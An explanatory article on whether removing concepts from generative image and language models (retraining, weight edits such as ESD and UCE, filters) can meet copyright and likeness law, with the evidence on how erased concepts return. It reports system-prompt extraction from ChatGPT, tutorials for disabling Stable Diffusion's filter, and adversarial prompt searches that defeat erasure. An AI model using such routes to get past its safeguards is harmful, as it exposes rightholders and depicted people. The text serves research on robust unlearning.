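# Can removing concepts from AI models satisfy legal duties over copyrighted works and personal likeness?

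## Generative models, protected works and likenesses

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Developers train them on very large collections of existing material, much of it under copyright and much of it showing real people. The models sometimes return a close copy of a protected work, or a convincing picture of someone who never agreed to it. To prevent this, developers may retrain the model without the material, alter the finished model, or check its inputs and outputs. Whether these measures satisfy a given law depends on what that law requires and on how the models work.

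Users can ask image services for pictures of famous characters or of private people. *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, the law firm Sterne Kessler's account of the lawsuit that Disney and Universal filed against the image company Midjourney in June 2025, includes the prompt "Darth Vader walking around the Death Star with a red lightsaber". Another user might upload a photograph of a private person, such as a classmate, and ask the service to change her clothes or place her somewhere she has never been. Pictures of Darth Vader, a character owned by a studio, are everywhere online, but the company does not know the classmate, and its training data may not contain any images of her.

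### From a prompt to an output

A generative model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study by the U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, illustrates the idea with the function 2x + 5. This function has the structure ax + b, with settings a = 2 and b = 5, so an input of 3 gives 11. If the settings are 4 and 7 instead, the same input gives 19. A modern neural network, the kind of function behind generative AI, has a far more elaborate structure and billions of settings, called weights.

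Training sets the model's weights. They start as random numbers, so the first outputs are meaningless. The developer's software runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The developer doesn't write a rule for the shape of Darth Vader's helmet, and the weights contain no entry under his name.

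For text, the desired output is the next token in a passage, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. When a user enters a prompt, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Most models will continue "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", because those words usually come next in the training text.

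Image models often work by diffusion. During training, the software adds random noise to a captioned picture and adjusts the model's weights until it can predict the noise, which allows it to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over a few dozen steps, with the prompt guiding each step. A request for Darth Vader guides the model towards images like those captioned with that name in the training data.

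When a user asks a model to alter a classmate's photograph, the user provides her face in the input, and the model needs only a general ability to depict faces, fabric and light. Deleting every picture of her from the training data would make the request little harder to fulfil.

### Memorisation and generalisation

Developers want a model to generalise, meaning that the patterns in its weights extend to cases outside the training data, such as when it draws a plausible face that belongs to nobody. A model memorises when it retains training material closely enough to reproduce it. The computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann, whose work the U.S. Copyright Office draws on, treat the difference as one of degree, with patterns in the weights ranging from highly abstract to so specific that they are the training data.

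A small test on Llama 3, a language model from Meta, shows that a model can retain a particular sentence. Researchers used the linguist Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each later word more than 90%. A general grasp of English would not be enough to predict those words. Image models can also retain particular images. When researchers entered the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into one, it produced a near-copy of a portrait in its training data.

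How often models memorise their training data is disputed. Google told the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI called memorisation rare and "a bug, not a feature". The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, take up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set takes up around 80,000. The model therefore cannot store all its training images, but it could store some. Music publishers suing Anthropic alleged 500 instances in which a plain request for a song's lyrics produced a nearly identical copy. Meta cited a study that put one language model's memorisation rate at about 1%, but the dataset held more than 200 million documents. The rate tends to rise with the size of the model, duplicates in the data and repeated training on the same item.

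A model's representation of a character falls somewhere between a memorised file and a general pattern. Thousands of different pictures of Darth Vader share the same features, and a model that has learned those features can draw him in a pose that no film showed. The law professor Matthew Sag calls this "the Snoopy problem": the more abstractly the law protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it.

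The image model CommonCanvas was trained on roughly 70 million images, all under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. Yet Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) show in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still yields a recognisable Mickey. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that the same model also produces Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man, with prompts as short as "Iron Man". These examples were selected, so they show that such outputs can occur but not how often. The training set included personal photographs, some from Disney World, in which Mickey appears, and the people who took them could license their own photographs but not Disney's character.

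A user can get a protected character from a model without naming it. According to the studios' complaint against Midjourney, the prompt "Superhero fight scene" produced one of their characters. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) tested five image models and a video model, and used the term "indirect anchoring" for the way words that never mention a character can still lead to it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI* (2024), prompts that named the character produced it almost every time, and prompts that only described it often did too. These experiments measured resemblance, which is much easier to establish than infringement. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are better evidence of the mechanism than of present rates.

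### Who can change a safeguard

Each request involves several parties. The developer trains the model, and a service provider runs it for the public. Midjourney does both, but many companies build their products on another firm's model. The user writes the prompt or uploads the photograph. The rightholder owns the copyright in the work that the output resembles, as Disney does for Darth Vader. The person depicted is the classmate, who may not know the service exists.

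Users usually reach a model through a larger system built by the provider. That system may include filters (checks outside the weights that block or alter prompts and outputs) and hidden instructions that accompany every request. In early 2024 a user persuaded ChatGPT to print what appeared to be its own hidden instructions. These directed it not to mention or describe copyrighted characters, and to rewrite prompts involving them so that the prompts described a specific different character.

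Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's service, and the weights stay on computers the provider controls. The provider can tighten a filter or replace the weights for every user at once. Users can change neither, though they can look for wording that gets past the filter. OpenAI and Anthropic offer models this way, and also let other companies build products on them without holding the weights.

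An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Microsoft and Google have released such models, and in 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office noted that people had downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than 6 million times in a month. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to use any filters with it. The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall copies already downloaded, and although a licence may forbid certain uses, it does not stop the software from running.

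People who download a model can also add concepts its developer left out. Using a technique called DreamBooth, they can train an image model a little further on pictures of a single subject, such as a pet, and then generate that subject in new settings. The same method works on pictures of a person. If a user alters the classmate's photograph on a home computer, no company receives a request that it could refuse.

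A model that runs on a customer's own device falls between these two arrangements. Apple, for example, distributes weights inside its software and can send new ones with an update.

Where a safeguard is applied therefore matters as much as how well it works. A change to a model's weights remains in every copy of the file, at least until someone retrains it, but a filter on the provider's servers does not protect copies run elsewhere. The file also contains any material the model has memorised, which is one reason courts have had to consider whether weights can themselves be a copy of a work.

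### What the three bodies of law protect

Copyright protects original works of authorship, such as a film, a drawing or a song lyric. In the United States, the owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, distribute it, perform or display it in public and make derivative works from it. A claimant must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of the work's original elements. The copy need not be exact, because substantial similarity is enough, and Bogen and colleagues stress that no formula determines when two works are that similar. Some copying is lawful, such as a parody that qualifies as fair use, a flexible defence in American law. *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2025) separates the questions that arise in EU law by stage: the copying involved in training, the content of the model, and the outputs. A measure that only blocks outputs does not resolve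 the training question. The rules on training vary by jurisdiction. The EU has exceptions for text and data mining, Japan has one for uses that do not aim at enjoyment of the work, and American courts apply fair use.

Copyright does not protect a style as such. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) gives the main reasons, which are that the law protects expression but not ideas, and that a style is hard to define apart from the works that show it. An output "in the style of" an artist can still infringe if it reproduces protected elements of one of that artist's works. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that courts do sometimes protect what people ordinarily call style.

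A character can be specific enough to qualify for protection. MLex's *Hollywood studios join copyright battles against GenAI by suing Midjourney* (2025) quotes Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, who said that "generating an image of Darth Vader is likely to be infringing". His concession carries some weight because he represents the AI company Stability AI in another case and thought some of the studios' claims excessive. The Midjourney case was still undecided in late September 2026, when the court was settling how the company would hand over its training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The line between a general character type and a protected character is hard for developers to apply, because a user may freely ask for a menacing space villain in black armour and indirect anchoring may still produce Darth Vader.

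Likeness law protects a person's recognisable face, body or voice. Copyright seldom helps the classmate, because the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. Most American states recognise a right of publicity, which a federal court named in 1953 in a dispute over pictures on baseball cards. It protects mainly against commercial exploitation, and its scope varies widely. Under California law, a game-show host could sue over an advertisement in which a robot in a blonde wig and gown evoked her without using her name or face. The classmate's injury is rarely commercial, so she may have a better claim for "false light", a privacy wrong that covers highly offensive false portrayals, but some states reject it. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that a federal right covering everyone, famous or not, was needed to fill these gaps. Other countries, among them Germany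 and China, treat control over one's image as a personality right, which does not depend on fame. A single picture can also involve both copyright and likeness, as an image of Iron Man without his helmet does by showing Marvel's character with an actor's face.

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, whether or not that information is flattering, secret or commercially valuable. It gives rights to the classmate, since a photograph of her is personal data, but not to Darth Vader. Since 2018, Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has let individuals demand that an organisation erase their data, subject to exceptions. Bogen and colleagues describe it as unsettled whether this right extends to a model trained on the data, though machine-learning researchers often assume that it does. Bogen and colleagues also explain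 why erasure might not achieve what the classmate wants. If a developer retrains its model without any record of her, and a user then types in her address and a few other details, the model may still infer something sensitive, such as her state of health, from training data about people like her.

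## What it means to remove a concept from a model

Someone who asks a company to "remove" a character or a face from its model could be asking it to retrain the model, edit the weights or add a filter. These measures act on different things, so a company can carry out one of them in full without preventing the outcome the person was worried about.

Data removal means taking material out of the training set and training the model again without it. The deleted files have no influence on the new weights, but the model still learns from everything that remains. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers filtered explicit pictures out of a set of 5 billion images and spent 150,000 hours of processor time on training. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares this model with version 1.4 on the same 4,703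 prompts. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from the older model and 417 from the retrained one. These counts don't show whether the retrained model learned nudity from explicit pictures that the filter missed or pieced it together from innocent ones.

Weight editing means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. It takes minutes or hours and leaves the training set unchanged. The developer can then run or publish the new model file in place of the old one.

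A filter does not change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without the filter gets the original behaviour. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images. Because the code was also public, users soon shared instructions for switching the filter off, including a tutorial that promised to do it "in 5 seconds".

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

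Bogen and colleagues sort these measures by aim. Removal targets the influence of particular training data on a model's weights, while suppression targets the model's outputs. Data removal serves the first aim, and weight editing and filters mostly serve the second. Research on unlearning began with removal. From about 2016, computer scientists looked for ways to honour a person's request to erase their data without retraining a whole model. They worked mainly on models that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as "cat" or "dog". When researchers turned to generative models, which have no such list, they added suppression to the field's goals and kept the name, although Bogen and colleagues think that suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning.

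One paper describes five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. For example, suppressing an output does not remove the data behind it. If a model has memorised a portrait, a filter can keep it out of the output, but the portrait is still in the weights.

Conversely, removing data does not reliably suppress an output. A developer could delete every copy of a phone number from the training set, and the model might still generate it because it has learned how phone numbers look. A model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man may still draw him, because the training set may contain many photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. CommonCanvas, a model trained only on openly licensed images, produced Mickey Mouse.

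The developer must also decide what to delete. If it deletes only the studio's own pictures of Spider-Man, pictures of people dressed as him remain. Deleting everything that might help the model depict him would mean removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, which would leave the model of little use for anything else. No technical rule determines where to stop between these extremes.

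Researchers usually test an edited model by prompting it and looking at the outputs, but a sample of outputs is weak evidence about what remains in the weights. A user can also supply the removed information in the prompt. No change to the model controls what people do with a picture once they have it, so even a harmless one can be used to cause harm. Removal and suppression also both tend to affect material that nobody meant to change.

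There are options between full retraining and a rough edit. Some methods organise training so that a later deletion requires retraining only part of the system, with the same guarantee as starting again. They have to be in place before training begins, so they can't be used on existing models such as Llama 3. Other methods adjust the weights and come with a mathematical proof that the result resembles a retrained model. Most of these proofs apply to older models that choose from a fixed list of answers.

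### The formal definition of unlearning

The proofs need a precise standard of resemblance. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey of the field, give the usual one. Let D be the training set and F the part of it to forget. Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model, and let U be the unlearning procedure, which takes that model and modifies it. Training involves chance, so each procedure yields a range of possible results with different probabilities. U meets the standard if the following holds for every set R of possible results:

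P[A(D without F) is in R] ≤ e^ε × P[U(A(D), D, F) is in R] + δ

The same inequality must hold with the two probabilities swapped. A "result" can be a feature of the weights or of the model's outputs. The numbers ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) set the tolerance, and if both are zero, unlearning must match retraining exactly.

If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, a result that occurs 20% of the time after retraining must occur between about 17% and 23% of the time after unlearning, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. An observer who saw only the result could hardly tell whether it came from retraining or unlearning.

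The definition suits a request to delete a particular file, but not a request to remove "Spider-Man", because it requires F, a list of training items, and a character is not a list. Gandikota and colleagues make the same distinction in their paper on erasing concepts, noting that a model may have learned a visual concept from a large and unknown part of the training data.

A model retrained without F is also the wrong benchmark for this purpose, because it may still produce the concept that was meant to be removed. Suppose it responds to a certain prompt with a recognisable Spider-Man 30% of the time. Under the definition, the unlearned model should do so about as often. A model that never drew him, which a film studio would prefer, would fail the test unless δ were at least 0.3, and a δ that large is far too loose to be meaningful.

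A private person's face raises the same problems. The developer would have to decide whether F includes only portraits of her or also family photographs and street scenes in which she appears in the background. Even a perfect choice of F would not help the classmate, whose face the user supplies with the request.

The definition is also hard to check. A direct comparison needs a retrained model, and unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining. Training is partly random, so even two models trained on identical data can give noticeably different outputs. For these reasons, researchers who want to remove a concept usually define success instead as the concept no longer appearing in outputs, and they change the weights to achieve that.

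### ESD: fine-tuning away from a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, is an early method of this kind. It fine-tunes a finished model, that is, trains it a little further, using only the name of the concept and no pictures of it.

At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in a half-finished picture, and it can do so with or without a prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution. Image services normally exaggerate this difference so that the picture follows the prompt closely. ESD does the opposite for the concept being removed, training the model to steer the picture away from that concept when a prompt names it.

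The starting point is a statement about probability. The edited model should produce an image x with a probability proportional to

P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

Here P₀ is the original model's probability, c is the concept, and η (eta) sets the strength of the removal. The lower term is the probability that the label c fits the image, so images that look very much like Darth Vader lose the most. A few steps of algebra, using Bayes' rule, turn this into a target for the noise prediction. Writing n₀ for the original model's prediction on a noisy picture x at step t, the target is:

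target = n₀(x, t) − η × [n₀(x, c, t) − n₀(x, t)]

If the original model predicts 0.2 at one point in the picture without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Darth Vader", the name contributes 0.3. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The edited model therefore learns to respond to the name by steering the image away from Darth Vader as strongly as the original steered it towards him.

ESD trains with two copies of the model, one of them frozen. The copy being trained partly denoises a picture with the concept's name as the prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture twice, with and without the name, and the formula combines the two predictions into a target. The software adjusts the copy being trained so that its prediction, given the name, moves closer to the target. ESD repeats this cycle 1,000 times. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which uses ESD as a comparison, expresses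 the training objective as minimising the average squared difference between the prediction and the target.

The effect depends on which weights the developer allows to change. A version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt influence the image. It mainly affects prompts that name the concept, so it suits removing a named artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and weakens the concept even when the prompt does not mention it. When researchers removed Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' styles also became less distinctive.

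In a study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a given artist had made an image. Genuine works by the artist averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and images the model made after ESD-x was applied 1.12. Objects were harder to remove. The researchers used ESD-u to remove ten classes one at a time, and on average an image classifier recognised the removed class in 78.2% of images before removal and 12.6% after. When churches were removed, they still appeared in about half of the images, often without their crosses.

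### UCE: rewriting the link between words and images

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes a model's weights without further training. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) calculate the new weights directly with a formula, in under a minute.

The formula applies to the cross-attention layers. A separate network first turns each phrase in the prompt into a list of numbers, called its text vector. The cross-attention layers multiply this vector by matrices (tables of weights) to get the numbers that shape the picture. One matrix determines which parts of the picture a word affects, and another determines what the word contributes there. UCE recalculates both in the same way, so a single matrix W, with original version W₀, is enough to explain it.

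The developer draws up two lists. The first contains phrases to edit, each with a text vector c and a new output v. To erase an artist, v can be the output that the original matrix gave for the plain word "art". The second list contains phrases to preserve, with text vectors p. The new matrix should make the following total as small as possible:

Σ ‖Wc − v‖² + Σ ‖Wp − W₀p‖²

The first sum measures how far the edited phrases are from their new outputs, and the second how far the preserved phrases have drifted from their old ones. This is a least-squares problem, the kind that arises when fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

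W = [Σ v cᵀ + Σ (W₀p) pᵀ] × [Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ]⁻¹

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a matrix, or table of numbers. The raised −1 denotes a matrix inverse. The first bracket links each phrase to its output, and the second corrects for phrases whose text vectors overlap.

UCE did better than ESD-u on the same ten object classes. After UCE, the classifier recognised the removed class in 2.6% of images, and recognition of the other nine classes stayed at about 80%, compared with 63% after ESD-u. *Empty SPACE* (2026) keeps UCE's substitution of one phrase for another, but repeats the calculation so that most entries in the resulting matrix are zero.

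### A small example

A model with only two image features shows what this kind of edit affects. The first feature is "looks like the character" and the second is "looks like an ordinary person". The character's name gives (1, 0), a description without the name, such as "tall figure in a black mask and cape", gives (0.9, 0.1), and the neutral word "man" gives (0, 1).

In this example, the name has the text vector (1, 0, 0), the description has (0, 1, 0) and "man" has (0, 0, 1). The original matrix W₀ has the rows (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0.1, 1), and each column is the output for one phrase. The developer redirects the name to (0, 1) and preserves the outputs for the other two phrases. Because the text vectors do not overlap, the second bracket in the formula is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it changes nothing. The new W has the rows (0, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 1).

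| Phrase | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Name | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Visual description | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| "Man" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The edit satisfies the formula perfectly, since both sums are zero. Typing the name now produces an ordinary man, but typing the description still produces 0.9 of the character. The edit changed the output for the name but not the model's ability to draw the mask and cape. Leaving the description off the preserved list would not help, because nothing in the formula would then push the description towards a new output.

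Real text vectors do overlap, so editing one phrase can also change others. If the description's vector were 0.9 of the name's plus 0.1 of that for "man", redirecting the name to "man" would also send the description to (0, 1), and neither phrase would produce the character. The same overlap can damage phrases that don't refer to the character. If the vector for "space villain" were half the name's and half that for "man", it would start at (0.5, 0.5) but give (0, 1) after the edit, so the phrase would produce an ordinary man instead of a villain.

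The developer could try to protect "space villain" by adding it to the preserved list. But no matrix can meet all the requirements, because the output for "space villain" is always the average of the outputs for the character's name and "man". The formula gives a compromise in which all three produce about (0.17, 0.83). The character's name then brings back some of his features, every ordinary man looks slightly like him, and the space villain still loses most of his features.

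### What the newer methods add

ESD and UCE were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its relatives. Newer image models such as FLUX process text and image together in shared layers, so there is often no separate cross-attention matrix to rewrite. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, therefore compare the final image with the one the original model would have made without a prompt. Their method traces the difference back through every denoising step and switches off the neurons that contribute most to the concept. In a test on five superheroes, including Batman and Superman, a detector found the character in 100% of images from the unedited FLUX model, 81% after ESD and 10% after the new method. For guns, knives and drugs, 43% of images still contained the object after the new method.

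*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called BLOCK, which uses a different part of recent models, a narrow layer that all text information must pass through to reach the image network. BLOCK replaces this layer with a trained substitute that gives nearly the same outputs but splits the signal into many separate features, only 32 of which are active for any one word. To remove a concept, it finds the features that the concept's name activates and redirects them to what an empty prompt would produce. Preparing the substitute takes 10 to 100 minutes, and each removal then takes about a second. Because the substitute is part of the network, a user cannot detach it as they would a filter, but anyone who already has the original model file still has the original layer.

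BLOCK's evaluation counts a style as removed when a classifier does not recognise it in the image. On FLUX, BLOCK scored 88.6% and UCE 67.4%. But the classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of the unedited model's images, so the unedited model would have scored about 68%. By this measure, BLOCK improved on the unedited model by about 20 points, and UCE did not improve on it. On another model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE was better at removing objects, scoring 84.5% to BLOCK's 68%.

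A service might receive removal requests from thousands of people, so a method may need to work at scale. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) removes people from a specialised generator that turns a photograph into a compact code and rebuilds the face from it in three dimensions. An earlier method, GUIDE, redirected every removed person to the same average face, and the remaining faces began to shift towards that average too. SUGAR learns a different substitute face for each removed person and penalises changes to the weights that matter most for similar faces.

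The SUGAR paper reports removing up to 200 people from an image model, and compares its method in detail with another, GUIDE, for between 1 and 50 removals. A face-recognition network scored how closely the faces that were supposed to survive matched their versions from before the edit. In one of the test sets, SUGAR scored 0.57 after one removal and 0.36 after fifty, while GUIDE fell from 0.33 to 0.01. In a study with 60 participants, most could not match a removed person to the new images under either method. They recognised the people who should have remained 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE.

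Some of the removed faces came from a collection outside the generator's training data, so there was nothing to delete from that data, but the edit still changed what the generator produced from a supplied photograph. This method comes closer to the classmate's situation than the others do. However, it requires pictures of each person who asks for removal, and the experiments did not cover general image editors, which can copy a face from an upload without rebuilding it from a code.

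### Damage to other concepts

Real edits regularly affect other concepts too, as in the toy example. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to remove the French horn, it disappeared almost completely, but recognition of the nine other objects fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. Stronger removal does more harm to other concepts. In their tests on nudity, a removal strength of η = 1 removed 83% of cases and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% of cases and lowered accuracy by 34%.

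Removing more concepts also does more damage to the model. With UCE, Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles at once with little change in image quality. When they erased 500, quality fell sharply, and the images' distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, rose from about 15 to 72.

The order of the requests also matters. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies how to remove a combination, such as a particular object in a particular style, while keeping each part available separately. A service might want this if it allows pictures of a public figure but not in one studio's style. In a test that removed six combinations one after another, ESD and UCE suppressed every forbidden combination, but accuracy on other objects dropped to 24% and 19%, respectively. The paper's own method, which pushes the forbidden combinations away from the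 model's general representation of the object, suppressed 91% of them and kept accuracy on other objects at 83%.

Average quality scores can hide damage to concepts close to the removed one, because most test prompts are unrelated to it. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) measured related concepts separately. They removed Brad Pitt, the footballer Lionel Messi, Mickey Mouse and Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and used a second AI model to judge the images.

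| Method | Target absent | Related concepts still correct | General concepts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 98% | 23% | 55% |
| ESD-u | 97% | 36% | 77% |
| UCE | 92% | 57% | 67% |
| MACE, a 2024 method for mass removal | 99% | 17% | 22% |
| TILDE | 99% | 64% | 87% |

The unedited model had an overall accuracy of 89%. Every method in the table removed the characters most of the time, but with each one, at least a third of the images of related concepts were wrong.

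TILDE, the method George and colleagues propose, first defines what the edited model should produce. It lowers the probability of images that score above a threshold on a detector for the concept and keeps the relative proportions of all the others. If a prompt originally produced Mickey Mouse half the time, a cartoon dog 30% of the time and a cartoon cat 20%, removing Mickey should still leave dogs and cats in a ratio of three to two. The threshold helps preserve related concepts. In a test on Pikachu without it, the method removed him completely, but only 8% of images of related concepts were still correct.

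This approach gives removal a clear target, but how good that target is depends on the detector. In TILDE, a picture counts as Mickey Mouse if it is similar enough to phrases such as his name. That similarity score does not determine whether the picture is substantially similar to a protected work under copyright law. Bogen and colleagues also warn that suppressing images that resemble one drawing of Mickey may not suppress those that resemble another.

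The comparisons also come from researchers testing their own methods against rivals, and the results depend heavily on the model. ESD removed characters from 97% or more of images in the TILDE tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but when Zhang and colleagues applied ESD to FLUX, they still found the characters in 81% of images. A developer cannot assume that a method's published success rate will hold for a different model.

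### Filters on prompts and outputs

Filters avoid this kind of damage because they do not change the weights, but they make other mistakes, which depend on what they examine.

A prompt filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model. The simplest filters block a list of names, and others use a second model to judge what the user is asking for. Some services rewrite the prompt instead of refusing it. In the toy example, blocking only the name leaves the same gap as the edit, because the description passes through and yields 0.9 of the character. A filter that reads only text will also miss a face in an uploaded photograph.

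An output filter checks the finished picture. If it blocks every picture with a character score above 0.5, it catches both those prompted by the character's name and those prompted by a description, since the pictures are similar. But it doesn't account for why someone wanted the picture, so it treats a lawful parody much like an unlawful copy. Bogen and colleagues stress that a filter broad enough to catch every version of Spider-Man would probably also catch other superheroes in similar colours.

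Even a low error rate matters at scale. If a service makes a million images a day and 1% show a protected character, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would let 500 through each day. It would also block 9,900 harmless images, slightly more than the 9,500 it rightly blocks.

An image-matching filter reduces each output to a short numerical fingerprint and blocks it if the fingerprint is close enough to that of a picture in a reference library. A filter for song lyrics can compare the words directly. Matching works well against near-copies, such as a memorised portrait, and a strict threshold causes few false alarms. But a new picture of Darth Vader in a pose from no film may match nothing in the library. A looser threshold catches more such pictures but also causes more false alarms.

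Filters also need information about what they block. If a developer removed every trace of Spider-Man from the weights, the output filter would still have to contain enough detail to recognise him. Likewise, to keep the classmate's face out of every new picture, the provider would have to store a record of her face and compare it with other people's images.

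## How much removed content comes back

Recovery is the return of removed content, whether accidental or deliberate. It can happen in four ways, which a court might judge differently. An ordinary user may bring back a character by describing him instead of naming him. A developer may unintentionally revive the character by training the edited model further on harmless material. An engineer who compresses the weights to save memory may cancel the edit. Someone who holds the weights may also deliberately try to restore the character.

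Researchers usually measure recovery as the share of outputs in which a detector finds the removed concept. Comparing this share with the original model's shows how much the edit achieved. Image researchers rarely also compare it with the share from a model never trained on the material, which shows how often the concept would appear anyway.

### Early findings

Researchers first tested edited models mostly by typing in the removed name. In 2023, Minh Pham and co-authors instead tried textual inversion, which uses pictures of a subject to find an artificial word that makes the model draw it. Such words could bring back supposedly erased concepts, according to *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025). *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) used pictures of removed concepts, such as churches, to search for starting noise from which an edited model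 would rebuild those pictures. The search succeeded for every picture in the collection, and the noise it found resembled the noise a model normally starts from.

Both searches required pictures of the concept and access to the weights. Two other papers found that removed content can return even when no one is trying to recover it. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that training an edited image model on unrelated pictures could bring back removed concepts. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported a similar effect when researchers compressed language models.

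### Descriptions that avoid the name

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five removal methods on 206 concepts, including 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles and 30 brand logos. It prompted the edited models with each concept's name, with nicknames and synonyms, and with short and long descriptions that never mention the name. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, and human readers checked that they described the right concept. A classifier then looked for the concept in the images.

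Most methods blocked a removed concept well when the prompt named it, but noticeably less well when the prompt only described it. Dogs came back when the prompt described a loyal, playful companion, and descriptions also brought back Van Gogh's style and the Converse logo. But Wei and colleagues wrote their descriptions to point at the removed concept, so their results can't show how often users would bring it back by accident.

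A prompt that simply names a removed concept can also bring it back. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) removed ten kinds of everyday object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 150 images of each with simple prompts that named the object. A detector found the object in 96.1% of the original model's images. It still found the object in 26.5% of images after removal with ESD, 18.5% with UCE and 15.0% with Receler, which includes training against hostile prompts.

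A program then searched for wording that would defeat the edit. The shares rose to 66.7% for ESD and 36.9% for UCE, while Receler's stayed at 14.8%. People don't phrase requests this way by accident, so these figures measure deliberate recovery. They also show that training against hostile prompts can protect a model from that kind of prompt.

Language models pose a similar problem when a user asks for the substance of a work instead of its exact words. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models on translated historical Dutch literature, then applied an unlearning method to the models. Another language model scored the outputs for similarity to the books in plot, character, narrative voice and writing style. Unlearning reduced the similarity substantially but left detectable traces of style.

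Those traces are hard to interpret, because the models already showed some similarity to the books before training on them. Scharrenberg and Sun also read EU copyright law broadly, treating stylistic choices as relevant to infringement, and they say legal experts would need to validate the scores. They cite a 2025 study by Jia and colleagues that is more worrying for rightholders, because it found that models could pass a test on the removed text and still reproduce content from related material, such as fan fiction.

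### Harmless training that revives a concept

Companies often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it on their own material. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested how this affects earlier removals by applying seven removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. In one test they removed 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. In another they removed Iron Man and fine-tuned on other characters. The table gives the share of version 1.4's images in which an automated judge detected the removed person or character.

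| Method | Celebrities after removal | Celebrities after fine-tuning | Iron Man after removal | Iron Man after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 0% | 10% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 10% | 27% |
| SDD | 56% | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 0% | 37% |
| SHS | 8% | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| SalUn | 36% | 94% | 0% | 10% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

Iron Man came back much less often than the celebrities did, although that test was small, with margins of error of up to 17 percentage points. UCE's results barely changed in either test. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that its formula, which maps a name directly to a more general idea such as "a person", is harder for later training to disturb. This stability helps only if the removal worked. When they used UCE against violent and other unsafe images, 65% of outputs were unsafe after removal and 67% after fine-tuning.

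A removed concept can reappear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In one case, a fine-tuned model generated a car when prompted for an aeroplane, although the researchers had earlier removed cars from the model. Four of the seven removal methods, including UCE, produced such errors in at least one test. With MACE, removed celebrities from a list of ten began to reappear after only 20 steps of fine-tuning.

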